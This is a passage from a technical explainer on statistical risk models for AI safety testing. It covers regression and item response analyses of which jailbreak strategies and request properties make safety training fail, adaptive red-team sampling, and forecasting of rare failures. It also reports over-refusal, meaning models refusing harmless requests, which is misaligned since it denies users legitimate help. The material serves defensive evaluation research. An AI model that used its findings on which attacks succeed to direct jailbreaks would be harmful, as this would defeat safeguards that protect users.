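log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u + v

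The x's are the properties, and the β's are fixed effects, the same for every request and model. Each base request has its own random intercept u, and each tested model has its own random intercept v. The regression treats the u's as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates their variance, which measures how much requests differ after accounting for the listed properties.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the baseline is −3 and one property, here a conditional form, adds 1.5. If a rare language adds 1.0, the chances of failure are:

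| Request | Log-odds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither property | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Conditional form | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Rare language | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Both | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Both, with an interaction of −1.0 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Both, with an interaction of +1.0 | +0.5 | 62.2% |

Separately, the two properties raise the chance of failure by 13.5 and 7.2 percentage points. Together they raise it by 33.1 points, even though their effects add up on the log-odds scale. If the effects don't add up on that scale either, the model needs an extra term, β₁₂x₁x₂, called an interaction. If β₁₂ is −1.0, the rare language makes no difference to the chance of failure when the request is a conditional. The differences between the MLCommons hazards narrow under attack, which is also a negative interaction.

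These chances are for a typical request, one with u = 0. The average failure rate is higher because requests with a large u fail very often. If the u's have a standard deviation of 1.92, as in the red-teaming study below, requests with neither property fail about 12% of the time on average, compared with 4.7% for the typical one. A developer needs the average to forecast the number of failures.

### A regression on 47,408 ratings

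Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a model of this kind to jailbreaks. Both work for Appen, which sells human data annotation to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that annotation is valuable. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. They labelled each scenario with an attack strategy, such as role play, and wrote it once as text and once as text with an image, which made 726 prompts. Four language models, all since superseded, answered every prompt once. Seventeen people then rated the 2,904 replies for harm, giving 47,408 ratings.

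The regression predicted whether an attack succeeded, from the model, the use of an image, the strategy, the harm category and the way the image carried the attack. After accounting for these, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters. Logistic regression also has a built-in variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, for chance in each individual outcome. The prompts' share of the unexplained variance is therefore:

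3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) ≈ 0.50

About half of the variation that the listed properties did not explain came from differences between individual requests. The standard deviation between requests was 1.92 in log-odds, so the odds of failure for a request one standard deviation above average were 6.8 times those for an average one. If safety training had a 10% chance of failing on the average request, it would have a 43% chance of failing on a request one standard deviation above average and a 1.6% chance on a request one standard deviation below.

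Judging roughly from the published coefficients, the properties explained about a seventh of the variance between requests. Weighted by the number of prompts of each kind, the differences between strategies, harm categories and image methods have a variance of about 0.6, out of a total of 4.27 (0.6 + 3.67). Chance differences between small groups of prompts probably inflate the 0.6. But the list of properties was crude, with only three harm categories and no measure of how openly a prompt stated its aim or what an answer would provide, so a better list might explain much more.

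Removing the image multiplied the odds of failure by 10.9 for GPT-4o, 3.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Pixtral 12B, but lowered them for Qwen VL Plus (a multiplier of 0.37). Because the effect varied so much, a single coefficient for all four models would have described each of them poorly.

Two follow-up papers used the same scenarios on the next generation of models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) combines data from both generations and reports a variance of 2.32 between prompts, or 39% of the unexplained variance, though its regression had not fully converged. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) reports a variance of about 3.0 and concludes that the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because all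 three come from the same company and rely on the same 363 scenarios.

### Why more requests help more than more ratings

Even with 47,408 ratings, Van Doren and Ford could estimate the effects of strategies only roughly. The coefficient for role play, compared with adding distracting noise, was 1.43 with a standard error of 0.41. None of the other named strategies differed clearly from noise. They estimated the effect of removing the image more precisely, with a standard error of 0.07.

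The difference arises because each scenario used only one strategy but came both with and without an image. Comparing strategies therefore means comparing different scenarios, some of which are riskier for unrelated reasons. Those reasons cancel out when comparing the same scenario with and without an image.

If a property splits N requests into two equal groups and the requests' standard deviation is 1.92, the standard error of the property's coefficient is at least 2 × 1.92 / √N, however many replies researchers collect. This minimum is 0.20 for 363 requests, and estimating a coefficient to within ±0.5 takes at least about 230 requests. Researchers can avoid this limit for wording and language by rewriting each request, as Klerings and colleagues did with their eight grammatical forms, but changing the subject makes a different request. Estimates for subjects therefore need many more requests,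 and the MLCommons benchmark has only 24 per hazard.

Even the 0.07 is probably too small. Each reply received about 16 ratings, and the regression had no term for the individual reply, so it counted one harmful reply as roughly 16 separate pieces of evidence. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study couldn't fully separate a request's risk from chance variation in the replies.

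### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to measure the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of the people answering them. Researchers now apply it to safety benchmarks, treating each model as a test-taker and each request as a question. The usual version gives each request two parameters:

chance of a safe reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the request's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If a request has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with ability 2 replies safely 88% of the time and a model with ability 0 does so 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures would be 62% and 38%.

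When every request has a discrimination of 1, the log-odds of failure are b − θ. This is the mixed-effects model without any properties, and the difficulty b acts as the request's random intercept.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter formula to eight benchmarks, using replies from 192 models to about 5,000 requests and questions. They then looked for a few underlying traits that would account for the abilities of the 134 models with complete data. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three traits "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

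The 77% describes how models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, not how well anyone can predict which requests will fail.

Language models that scored well on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal (correlations of −0.67 and −0.77). High scores on the harmful sets therefore partly reflect a readiness to refuse anything that looks suspicious. A risk model fitted only to harmful requests would have the same problem, and might rate a form of request or a language as safe because language models refuse everything in it.

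The third trait, contextual harm, is the least certain. One statistical criterion supported two traits rather than three. Contextual harm also combines the only two benchmarks that judge responses by searching for fixed phrases, so it may partly reflect the method of judging.

### Short tests for models

Item response theory also lets evaluators test a model with far fewer requests. The information a request provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the request's discrimination and P is the chance of a safe reply. If two requests have equal discrimination, one that the model handles safely half the time is about five times as informative as one it handles safely 95% of the time. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each reply and sends the most informative request next.

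Using about ten adaptively chosen items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random ones. The resulting rankings of models correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. But with 50 items, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report similar savings on most of six benchmarks, though random selection worked about as well on HarmBench. They warn that the fitted difficulties depend on which models were tested and are not intrinsic to the requests.

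Ten requests can be enough to rank a model, but they can't show which kinds of request it fails on. To identify those kinds, researchers need to know what makes a request difficult.

### The missing step

The difficulties from item response theory could serve as the outcome in a second regression:

b = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ε

The γ's measure how much each property adds to a request's difficulty, and ε is the part that the properties don't explain. If the difficulties had a variance of 4 and ε had a variance of 3, the properties would explain a quarter of the variance in difficulty. That share would be the most direct measure of how much a risk model can explain.

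Researchers in educational testing have used such explanatory item response models since the 1970s, according to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026). The closest work on language models is *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), which predicts a question's difficulty from its content so that large benchmarks take fewer resources to calibrate. But no published study seems to have regressed the difficulty of harmful requests on properties such as wording, language and subject.

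Much of the data needed to build a risk model already exists. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their results for every item, and *SORRY-Bench* sorts its requests by topic. The main remaining task would be to label the requests' other properties. The benchmarks were not designed to vary those properties independently, so a first model would give a better estimate of how much the properties explain together than of each one's effect.

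Using many models helps because, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* points out, a single model's errors reflect both a question's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses. The paper also notes that an explanation based on properties listed by experts is only as complete as their list. It instead has a language model propose explanations and keeps those that predict difficulty on new questions. For harmful requests, this method might find properties that nobody has thought to label.

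### Predicting refusal from the text alone

A risk model can also be trained directly on the words of a request, without labelled properties. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent 10,000 questions from Quora to an early version of ChatGPT, used one classifier to label the replies as refusals or compliance, and trained others to predict that label from the question. On 985 questions whose replies they had labelled by hand, a neural language model called BERT was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a logistic regression on words and short phrases.

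BERT was only about 7 percentage points more accurate than always predicting compliance, which would have been right about 69% of the time. The test sample began as 400 sincere questions and 600 that Quora considered insincere, and ChatGPT complied with 93% of the first group and 53% of the second. BERT and the regression also predicted refusal of any question, harmful or not, rather than failure on harmful requests specifically.

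In the regression, names of controversial figures, plural names for groups of people and insulting adjectives predicted refusal, while "what are" predicted compliance. These words may not have caused the refusals. Reuter and Schulze acknowledge that ChatGPT may avoid controversial figures, or that people may ask worse questions about them.

### Dividing over-refusals among their sources

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used a better design to study over-refusal in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They asked 16 open models to do three harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. Each prompt asked how a certain kind of person would answer, using one of 15 personas and one of nine phrasings. Testing every combination would have required too many prompts, so they drew ten combinations at random for each text, balancing how often each persona and phrasing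 appeared. This kept persona and phrasing from varying together.

Knowing which model was used changed the distribution of refusals the most, followed by knowing the task, the persona and the phrasing. In a logistic regression, rating offensiveness added 4.16 to the log-odds of refusal compared with a logic task. The persona with the largest effect, a Black person, added 2.62 compared with the reference persona.

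The ranking of model choice above phrasing depends on which models and phrasings the study included. Refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B, so model choice was bound to have a large effect. The nine phrasings differed only slightly, so they had less chance to affect refusal. A study of similar models with more varied wording could rank phrasing above model choice. Any estimate of the share of refusal failures that a property explains also depends on which values of that property and the others were tested.

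The study also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and didn't check the results by hand. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) checked a similar method on 200 replies and found that it agreed with the human majority only 80% of the time and counted too many refusals.

### Properties that occur together

Properties of requests often occur together in benchmarks in ways that keep a regression from separating their effects. Requests about cybersecurity, for example, tend to contain technical terms. If almost every request with technical terms is also about cybersecurity, the data can't show whether the subject or the vocabulary causes the failures. The regression will still produce a coefficient for each, but small changes to the data can shift the effect from one to the other.

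In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), the researchers tried to replace their experimental conditions with three measured image properties. Each property had only one value within each condition, so the regression could barely distinguish the properties' effects, and the researchers reported the results by condition instead.

Even a carefully matched study can have this problem. Ford and colleagues translated their 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish and found that the odds of success were 0.45 times those in English for role-play attacks and 1.58 times those in English for harmful images. But English speakers rated the English replies and Spanish speakers rated the Spanish ones, so language and raters changed together. The researchers argue that stricter or more lenient raters would have moved every result in the same direction. That rules out a uniform difference between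 the groups as the explanation, but one group might still have been stricter about images in particular.

### Paraphrases in both training and test data

A risk model can look accurate on test data because its training data contained the same requests in other words. Suppose a researcher writes 100 requests in eight forms each and puts a random 80% of the 800 prompts in the training set. The chance that a test prompt has none of its seven paraphrases in the training set is about 1 in 78,000. A flexible model can therefore do well on the test by memorising which requests are risky, without learning why. Because so much of the risk depends on the individual request, the test could greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

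The remedy is to keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split. The risk model then has no estimate of u for a new request and must rely on the properties, as it would in real use. Holding out a whole language or model is a harder test. Kirch and colleagues' probes did much worse on jailbreak methods left out of training, and a risk model may also do much worse on a language left out of its training data.

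Researchers should also check calibration, for example whether about 10% of the requests with a predicted risk of 10% fail. A model can rank requests well by risk and still predict five times as many failures as occur.

### Judge errors that vary with the property

If a judge wrongly flags harmless replies more often in one language than in another, a regression will produce a false coefficient for language. For example, if safety training fails on 5% of requests in both languages, and the judge misses 20% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in the first language and 10% in the second, the second language will get a coefficient of 0.91 (an odds ratio of 2.5) when the true coefficient is zero. Collecting more replies would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

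Human raters can cause the same problem. Ford, Van Doren and Dix reported that failure rates rose between model generations, from 9% to 19% for Claude and from 19% to 27% for GPT. Ford and colleagues later reported English failure rates of 11% and 18% for the same newer models on the same prompts. The second paper used nine of the twelve original English raters, chosen to match the Spanish group, and apparently the same replies. If so, removing three raters made an apparent decline in safety disappear. Random intercepts for raters help only when the raters overlap enough across the models and languages being compared.

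### Rare failures

A regression provides little information about failure when the requests almost never fail. At Claude Fable 5.1's lower failure rate, 0.47%, collecting 100 failures would take about 21,000 replies. A common but disputed rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per coefficient, so 100 failures would support only ten coefficients. Accuracy is also a useless measure here, because a model that always predicted a safe reply would be right 99.53% of the time.

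When a group has the same outcome every time, its coefficient has no finite best estimate. In the persona study, Qwen2.5-32B never refused, and its coefficient relative to Llama2-13B was −19.34. Taken literally, this means its odds of refusing were about 250 million times lower, which no experiment of that size could establish.

Regularisation reduces this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards moderate values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it by fitting their formula separately to each half of their models. The 25 AdvBench requests with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half without regularisation, and 68% with it.

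Researchers can also do less judging by keeping every failure and only some of the safe replies. If they keep one safe reply in 20, the baseline log-odds of failure rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, and they must subtract this before predicting real failure rates. The other coefficients stay about the same as long as the selection depends only on whether the reply was a failure. This saves less when researchers have to judge the replies to find the failures.

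### Coefficients that change with the model

A risk model can become outdated when a developer releases a new version of the AI model. In Ford, Van Doren and Dix's regression, removing the image raised the log-odds of failure by 2.10 for GPT-4o but lowered them by only 0.05 for its successor, GPT-5. Using the GPT-4o coefficient to choose test prompts for GPT-5 would have led testers to focus on text-only prompts without good reason.

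A mixed-effects model can measure this kind of variation if it includes random slopes, which let a property's effect differ between tested models:

log-odds of failure = β₀ + (β₁ + w)x₁ + … + u + v

Here w is the difference between one model's slope and the average slope β₁. If the w's vary little, the average slope is a reasonable guess for a new model. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) used a similar method to study how a problem's length affects how often models fail to solve it. The average slope was 0.118, and the variance of the slopes was 0.006, which the paper calls very small. But that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.077, almost two thirds of the average slope, so a new model's slope could differ substantially from the average. The variance is also uncertain because the study included only five models.

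A model can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same questions to one commercial endpoint two months apart, and its scored answers differed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Researchers therefore need to record when they collected replies and check an old risk model against new replies before using it.

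## Can a risk model show red-teamers where to look?

A risk model can help red-teamers, though it will miss many failures. In a test on harmful requests, a statistical model picked out a tenth of the requests that had looked safe in a first round of testing. That tenth contained 25% of the failures found later in one language model and 19% in another, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. How red-teamers should use such a model depends on whether they want to measure the overall failure rate or find serious failures.

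### Measuring a rate and finding failures

Suppose a risk model divides requests into two groups. Safety training fails on 1% of requests in the low-risk group, which holds 90% of all requests, and on 30% of those in the high-risk group, which holds the other 10%. The overall failure rate is 3.9%. A developer can run at most 1,000 tests, each on a different request.

| How the developer divides the tests | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Expected failures | Standard error of the overall rate |
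|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 900 | 100 | 39 | 0.55 points |
| Neyman allocation | 660 | 340 | 109 | 0.43 points |
| Everything on the high-risk group | 0 | 1,000 | 300 | No estimate |

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate for a fixed number of tests:

tests in a group ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

N is the number of requests in the group and p is its failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, which is largest when the group fails half the time. Using each group's share of requests for N, the products are 0.9 × 0.0995 = 0.090 and 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.046, which splits 1,000 tests into about 660 and 340. Testing in proportion to group size would need about 1,630 tests to be as precise.

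A tester who only wants to find failures should put all 1,000 tests into the high-risk group, but will learn nothing about the other 90% of requests. The two allocations differ even more if safety training fails on 99% of high-risk requests. Neyman allocation would then give that group only 100 tests, because the results are nearly certain in advance, while a search for failures would still give it all 1,000.

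The raw failure rate from targeted tests can also overstate the overall rate. In the example, 10.9% of tests fail under Neyman allocation, almost three times the true overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to average the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of requests.

Severity can change which group is better to test. If a failure in the low-risk group did 50 times as much damage, a test there would uncover more expected harm (0.01 × 50 = 0.5) than a test in the high-risk group (0.3 × 1 = 0.3). In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models were much harder to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other subjects, so testers who ranked subjects only by chance of failure would have been led away from it.

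*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one statistical model for both goals but chooses tests differently for each. To estimate a rate, it picks the input that will most reduce uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it considers only inputs that seem likely to fail and picks the one whose result is most uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the reasoning questions chosen this way, compared with 17% of those chosen randomly. On mathematics problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. However, the failures were less varied than those from random testing, so a red-teamer who finds many failures in one group may be seeing the same weakness repeatedly.

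Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so testers start from estimates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes running ten pilot tests in every group, then adding half a failure and half a success to each group's results. A group with no pilot failures then has an estimated failure rate of 4.5% instead of zero, so it still receives some of the remaining tests. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their estimates on a weaker model's answers. Their method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget, but they tested it on academic and visual questions, not refusals. A risk model could provide the starting estimates for harmful requests.

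### Learning from each result

Testers can also change the plan as results come in. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, balances tests of whatever already looks risky against tests of things they know little about. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, applied a version that uses features of each case to an AI agent handling airline customer service. They had 70 scenarios, such as cancelling a booking, and chose which to run as follows:

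1. Before any trials, they recorded 17 features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment. They also gave it an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action.
2. After every trial, they refitted a logistic regression to all the results so far. It predicted a chance of failure, q, for every scenario, including those they had not yet run.
3. They combined this prediction with the scenario's own results in a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible failure rate is. Its two parameters were 1 + 2q + failures and 1 + 2(1 − q) + successes.
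4. They drew one failure rate at random from each scenario's curve, multiplied it by the impact score, and ran the scenario with the highest product.

If the regression predicts a 30% chance of failure for an untested scenario, the curve's parameters are 1.6 and 2.4. Its average is 1.6 / (1.6 + 2.4) = 40%, but the curve is wide, so a draw may be very high or very low. After 40 trials with 4 failures, the average falls to 12.7% and the curve is much narrower. An untested scenario is therefore sometimes chosen for testing, while one with few failures in many trials rarely is.

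The table compares this method with simpler ones. Each figure is the impact-weighted number of failures found, as a percentage of what an oracle that knew every result in advance could have found. The two rules based on the observed failure rate chose a scenario at random 10% of the time.

| Rule for choosing the next trial | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
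| Each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without features | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

Most of the gain came from reacting to results and weighting by impact. With 50 trials, the features added only about 4 points to Thompson sampling, and beyond 100 trials they made no clear difference. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials, so every method eventually runs out of new ones, and the advantage over running each scenario in turn also shrinks as the budget grows.

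The results may not carry over to refusals. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and failed in slightly more than 40% of trials when tests rotated through the scenarios. If harmful requests fail 1% of the time, 50 tests have a 61% chance of finding no failures, which leaves an adaptive method with almost nothing to learn from. A risk model fitted to earlier data might then help much more than the features did here. The score also counts repeated failures of the same scenario, although a red-teamer gains little from finding the same failure ten times.

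*TS-Neyman* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to learn how much results vary within each group, rather than to find failures, so that testers can move toward Neyman allocation as they test.

### Tests on harmful requests

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this directly in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 requests from the AIR-Bench safety benchmark to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five replies to each. They then asked which requests with no failures in those five replies would fail in a separate run of 150 replies.

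For Qwen, sampling five replies per request was enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but it found only about half of the requests that produced at least one unsafe reply when 150 were sampled. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50% with five replies per request and 7.54% with 150, while the number of requests with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554.

To rank the requests, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model built from decision trees on the results of the five-reply run. Its inputs were an embedding of each request and 35 features of the text, such as its length and use of conditional words. They never split requests with the same intent between the training and test data.

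| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with no failure in five replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in the longer run | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed in the highest-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures in that tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

For Qwen, testing the tenth of requests that the trained model ranked highest found 201 vulnerable requests, 2.54 times the roughly 79 expected from a random tenth. A much simpler method, ranking requests by their similarity to ones that had already failed, found 2.40 times as many as random choice. For Gemma, the trained model found 1.87 times as many and the similarity ranking 1.68. Logistic regression on the same inputs found only 1.63 times as many for Qwen and 1.54 for Gemma, perhaps because the effects aren't additive or because it had more than 1,000 inputs and few failures to learn from.

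Some of the hidden failures may be judge errors. The judge agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 replies, and in the longer run it judged 150 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, about 14% of requests that drew only harmless replies would appear to fail. The ranking may therefore partly predict which requests produce replies that the judge misjudges. On a smaller benchmark, the highest-ranked tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures when Qwen had no safety instructions, which is too few to add much evidence.

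Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested adaptive sampling for measuring refusals rather than finding failures. They estimated how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o mini refused more than 95% of the time. Their method repeatedly picked the request whose next reply would most reduce uncertainty about that number. At the 95% threshold, it did no better than sending each request in turn. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the better of their two versions reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer replies.

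The threshold matters because most of the requests got a refusal almost every time. Starting with no information about a request, a tester needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that its refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80%. The method can therefore finish quickly with safe requests and concentrate on doubtful ones when the threshold is low, but it saves little when the threshold is high because nearly every request needs many replies. Developers of frontier models mostly care about very high refusal rates, where this kind of adaptive sampling helps least.

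### When testing finds nothing

Tests that find no failures are weak evidence of safety if failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model fails 1% of the time, 299 independent tests have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails one time in 100,000, the same chance would require about 300,000 tests. Kaur checked eight test suites against this kind of requirement and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

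Targeting can make a clean result more convincing. Suppose the developer in the first example retrains the model and wants to know whether the high-risk group's failure rate has fallen from 30% to 3%. If the rate is still 30%, 20 tests in that group would all come out safe less than 0.1% of the time. If it is now 3%, they would do so 54% of the time. With 20 tests drawn from all requests, the two chances are 45% and 79%, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the rate had fallen. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming in general, arguing that a test's usefulness depends on how much more often it succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one, which a high success rate alone doesn't show.

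Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how risky the worst request would be at deployment scale from a much smaller sample. They measured each request's chance of producing a harmful output, even when that chance was tiny, and took the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these follow a regular pattern:

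−log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n

Here p is the chance of failure for the worst request among n. Suppose −log p is 10 for the worst request in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a fifth with each tenfold increase in n, it should be 6.4 for the worst in 10,000 and about 5.1 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding chances of failure are 0.0045%, 0.034%, 0.17% and 0.6%. No request in the smallest sample was likely to fail in an ordinary test, but if the trend holds, larger samples will contain requests with a higher chance of failure.

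Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether safety training would fail on the worst request more than half the time.

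They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. A tester wanted to find the single most dangerous request for the money, and could have either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the test requests. They assumed Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain is modest, and it applies to choosing which model writes the requests, not which kinds of request to test. The same calculation for each language or subject might reveal a group that has a low average failure rate but includes some unusually dangerous requests, though that would need its own test.

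Later methods need fewer replies to measure such small chances. Seeing enough examples of a one-in-100,000 event may take about a million replies, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) pushed a model's activations towards unsafe answers, counted the harmful replies, and then corrected for the push. With 1,000 replies per request, the results broadly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. This method requires access to the model's activations. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead extrapolates from a few attempts at each request to the success rate after many attempts.

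### What a risk model can miss

A risk model built on listed properties can miss whatever nobody thought to record. Requests differed so much in Van Doren and Ford's data that a ranking based on the listed properties would place many dangerous requests among the ordinary ones. Embeddings can help because they capture aspects of meaning that nobody has listed. For Gemma, Broadwater and Broadwater found 1.73 times as many hidden failures with embeddings alone as random choice would find, but only 1.12 times as many with the 35 text features. Even so, about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the highest-ranked tenth.

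Attackers also adapt. If a developer tests and repairs the areas with the highest predicted risk, attackers have a reason to try others, and the old failure rates no longer predict where they will succeed. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests resemble past ones, and acknowledge that real adversaries may change theirs in response to the model. Adaptation matters less with people who ask directly and give up when the model refuses. For determined attackers, a developer needs a separate risk model fitted to jailbreaks and refitted often. A risk model fitted only to plain requests would have steered testers away from violent crimes, the hazard whose failure rate rose most under attack in the MLCommons benchmark.

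Past testing shapes the data, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Suppose two groups of requests both fail 5% of the time and a tester tries 20 from each. Each group has a 36% chance of showing no failures. If only one group shows a failure, a tester who always picks the group with the higher observed rate will keep returning to it and never find out that the other is just as risky. Collections of known failures have a similar bias. OpenAI's main safety test set, drawn from earlier models' bad conversations, is useful for checking repairs, but a risk model trained on it would mainly learn where those models were weak. Old results can also mislead when they come from a model with a different pattern of errors. Huang and colleagues found that using such data could increase the error of their estimates by up to 100 times.

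Testers can correct for much of this if they keep the safe results as well as the failures and record how likely each request was to be chosen. A request with a one-in-ten chance of being chosen then counts as ten, because it also represents nine similar requests that nobody tested. The correction can't work for requests that had no chance of being chosen.

### Why part of the budget should stay random

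Choosing some requests at random gives every request in the pool a chance of selection, including those the risk model rates as safe. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) analyses a case in which Neyman allocation never checks the prompts that a judge is certain about, so further testing will not reveal any mistakes the judge makes on them. Mixing in random choices solves this, but an even split between random choices and Neyman allocation can need nearly twice as many labels as the best possible design.

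If the developer in the first example keeps a smaller reserve, with 800 tests on the high-risk group and 200 on requests drawn at random, the expected number of failures found falls moderately, from 300 to about 248. The random tests give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and show whether the low-risk group is as safe as predicted.

Random tests can also reveal a weakness that the risk model has missed. Suppose 2% of all requests belong to a type that causes failures half the time, but the model rates them as low-risk because nobody recorded the property that makes them dangerous. Tests confined to the high-risk group would never find them. A set of 200 random tests has an 87% chance of producing at least one such failure, compared with 63% for 100 tests. Testers could then follow up with similar requests.

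The right size for the reserve depends on how much the developer trusts the risk model. A new language model, or one with very different safety training, needs a larger reserve at first because coefficients from its predecessor may no longer apply. Thompson sampling does some exploration on its own, but it explores less as evidence builds up, and it favours scenarios with high impact scores. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than "verified safe".

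The source of the random requests matters as much as their number. Random sampling from an English benchmark will never produce a request in Tajik, so real user requests are a better source where privacy rules allow it. Even then, a random reserve mostly finds common weaknesses. If a dangerous kind of request makes up one in 10,000, 200 random tests have only a 2% chance of including one, so testers will need expert judgement about severe harms to find it.

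## Can a risk model show where more safety-training data is needed?

A risk model can show a developer where safety training fails most often, but adding training data there doesn't always do the most good. The benefit also depends on how common the requests are, how much harm each failure does, and how much new examples would lower the failure rate. A risk model fitted to past failures can't predict that reduction.

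### Harm avoided per example

The value of adding a batch of safety examples for one group of requests is roughly:

harm avoided = share of harmful requests × severity × drop in failure rate

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 new examples and has to choose between two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate now | 50% | 20% |
| Failure rate after 1,000 new examples | 45% | 5% |
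| Failures prevented per 100,000 harmful requests | 50 | 1,500 |

Group A has the higher failure rate, but the same amount of data prevents 30 times as many failures in group B. The developer should add the data to A only if a failure there does more than 30 times as much damage as one in B, which is possible if A concerns weapons and B concerns insults.

Usage logs can supply the shares, and a risk model can supply the current failure rates. A developer can estimate the drop by running small trials. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics by training Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples from each of 20 candidate sets. The results correlated at 0.73 with those from full-size training, so the trials accounted for about half of the variation between sets.

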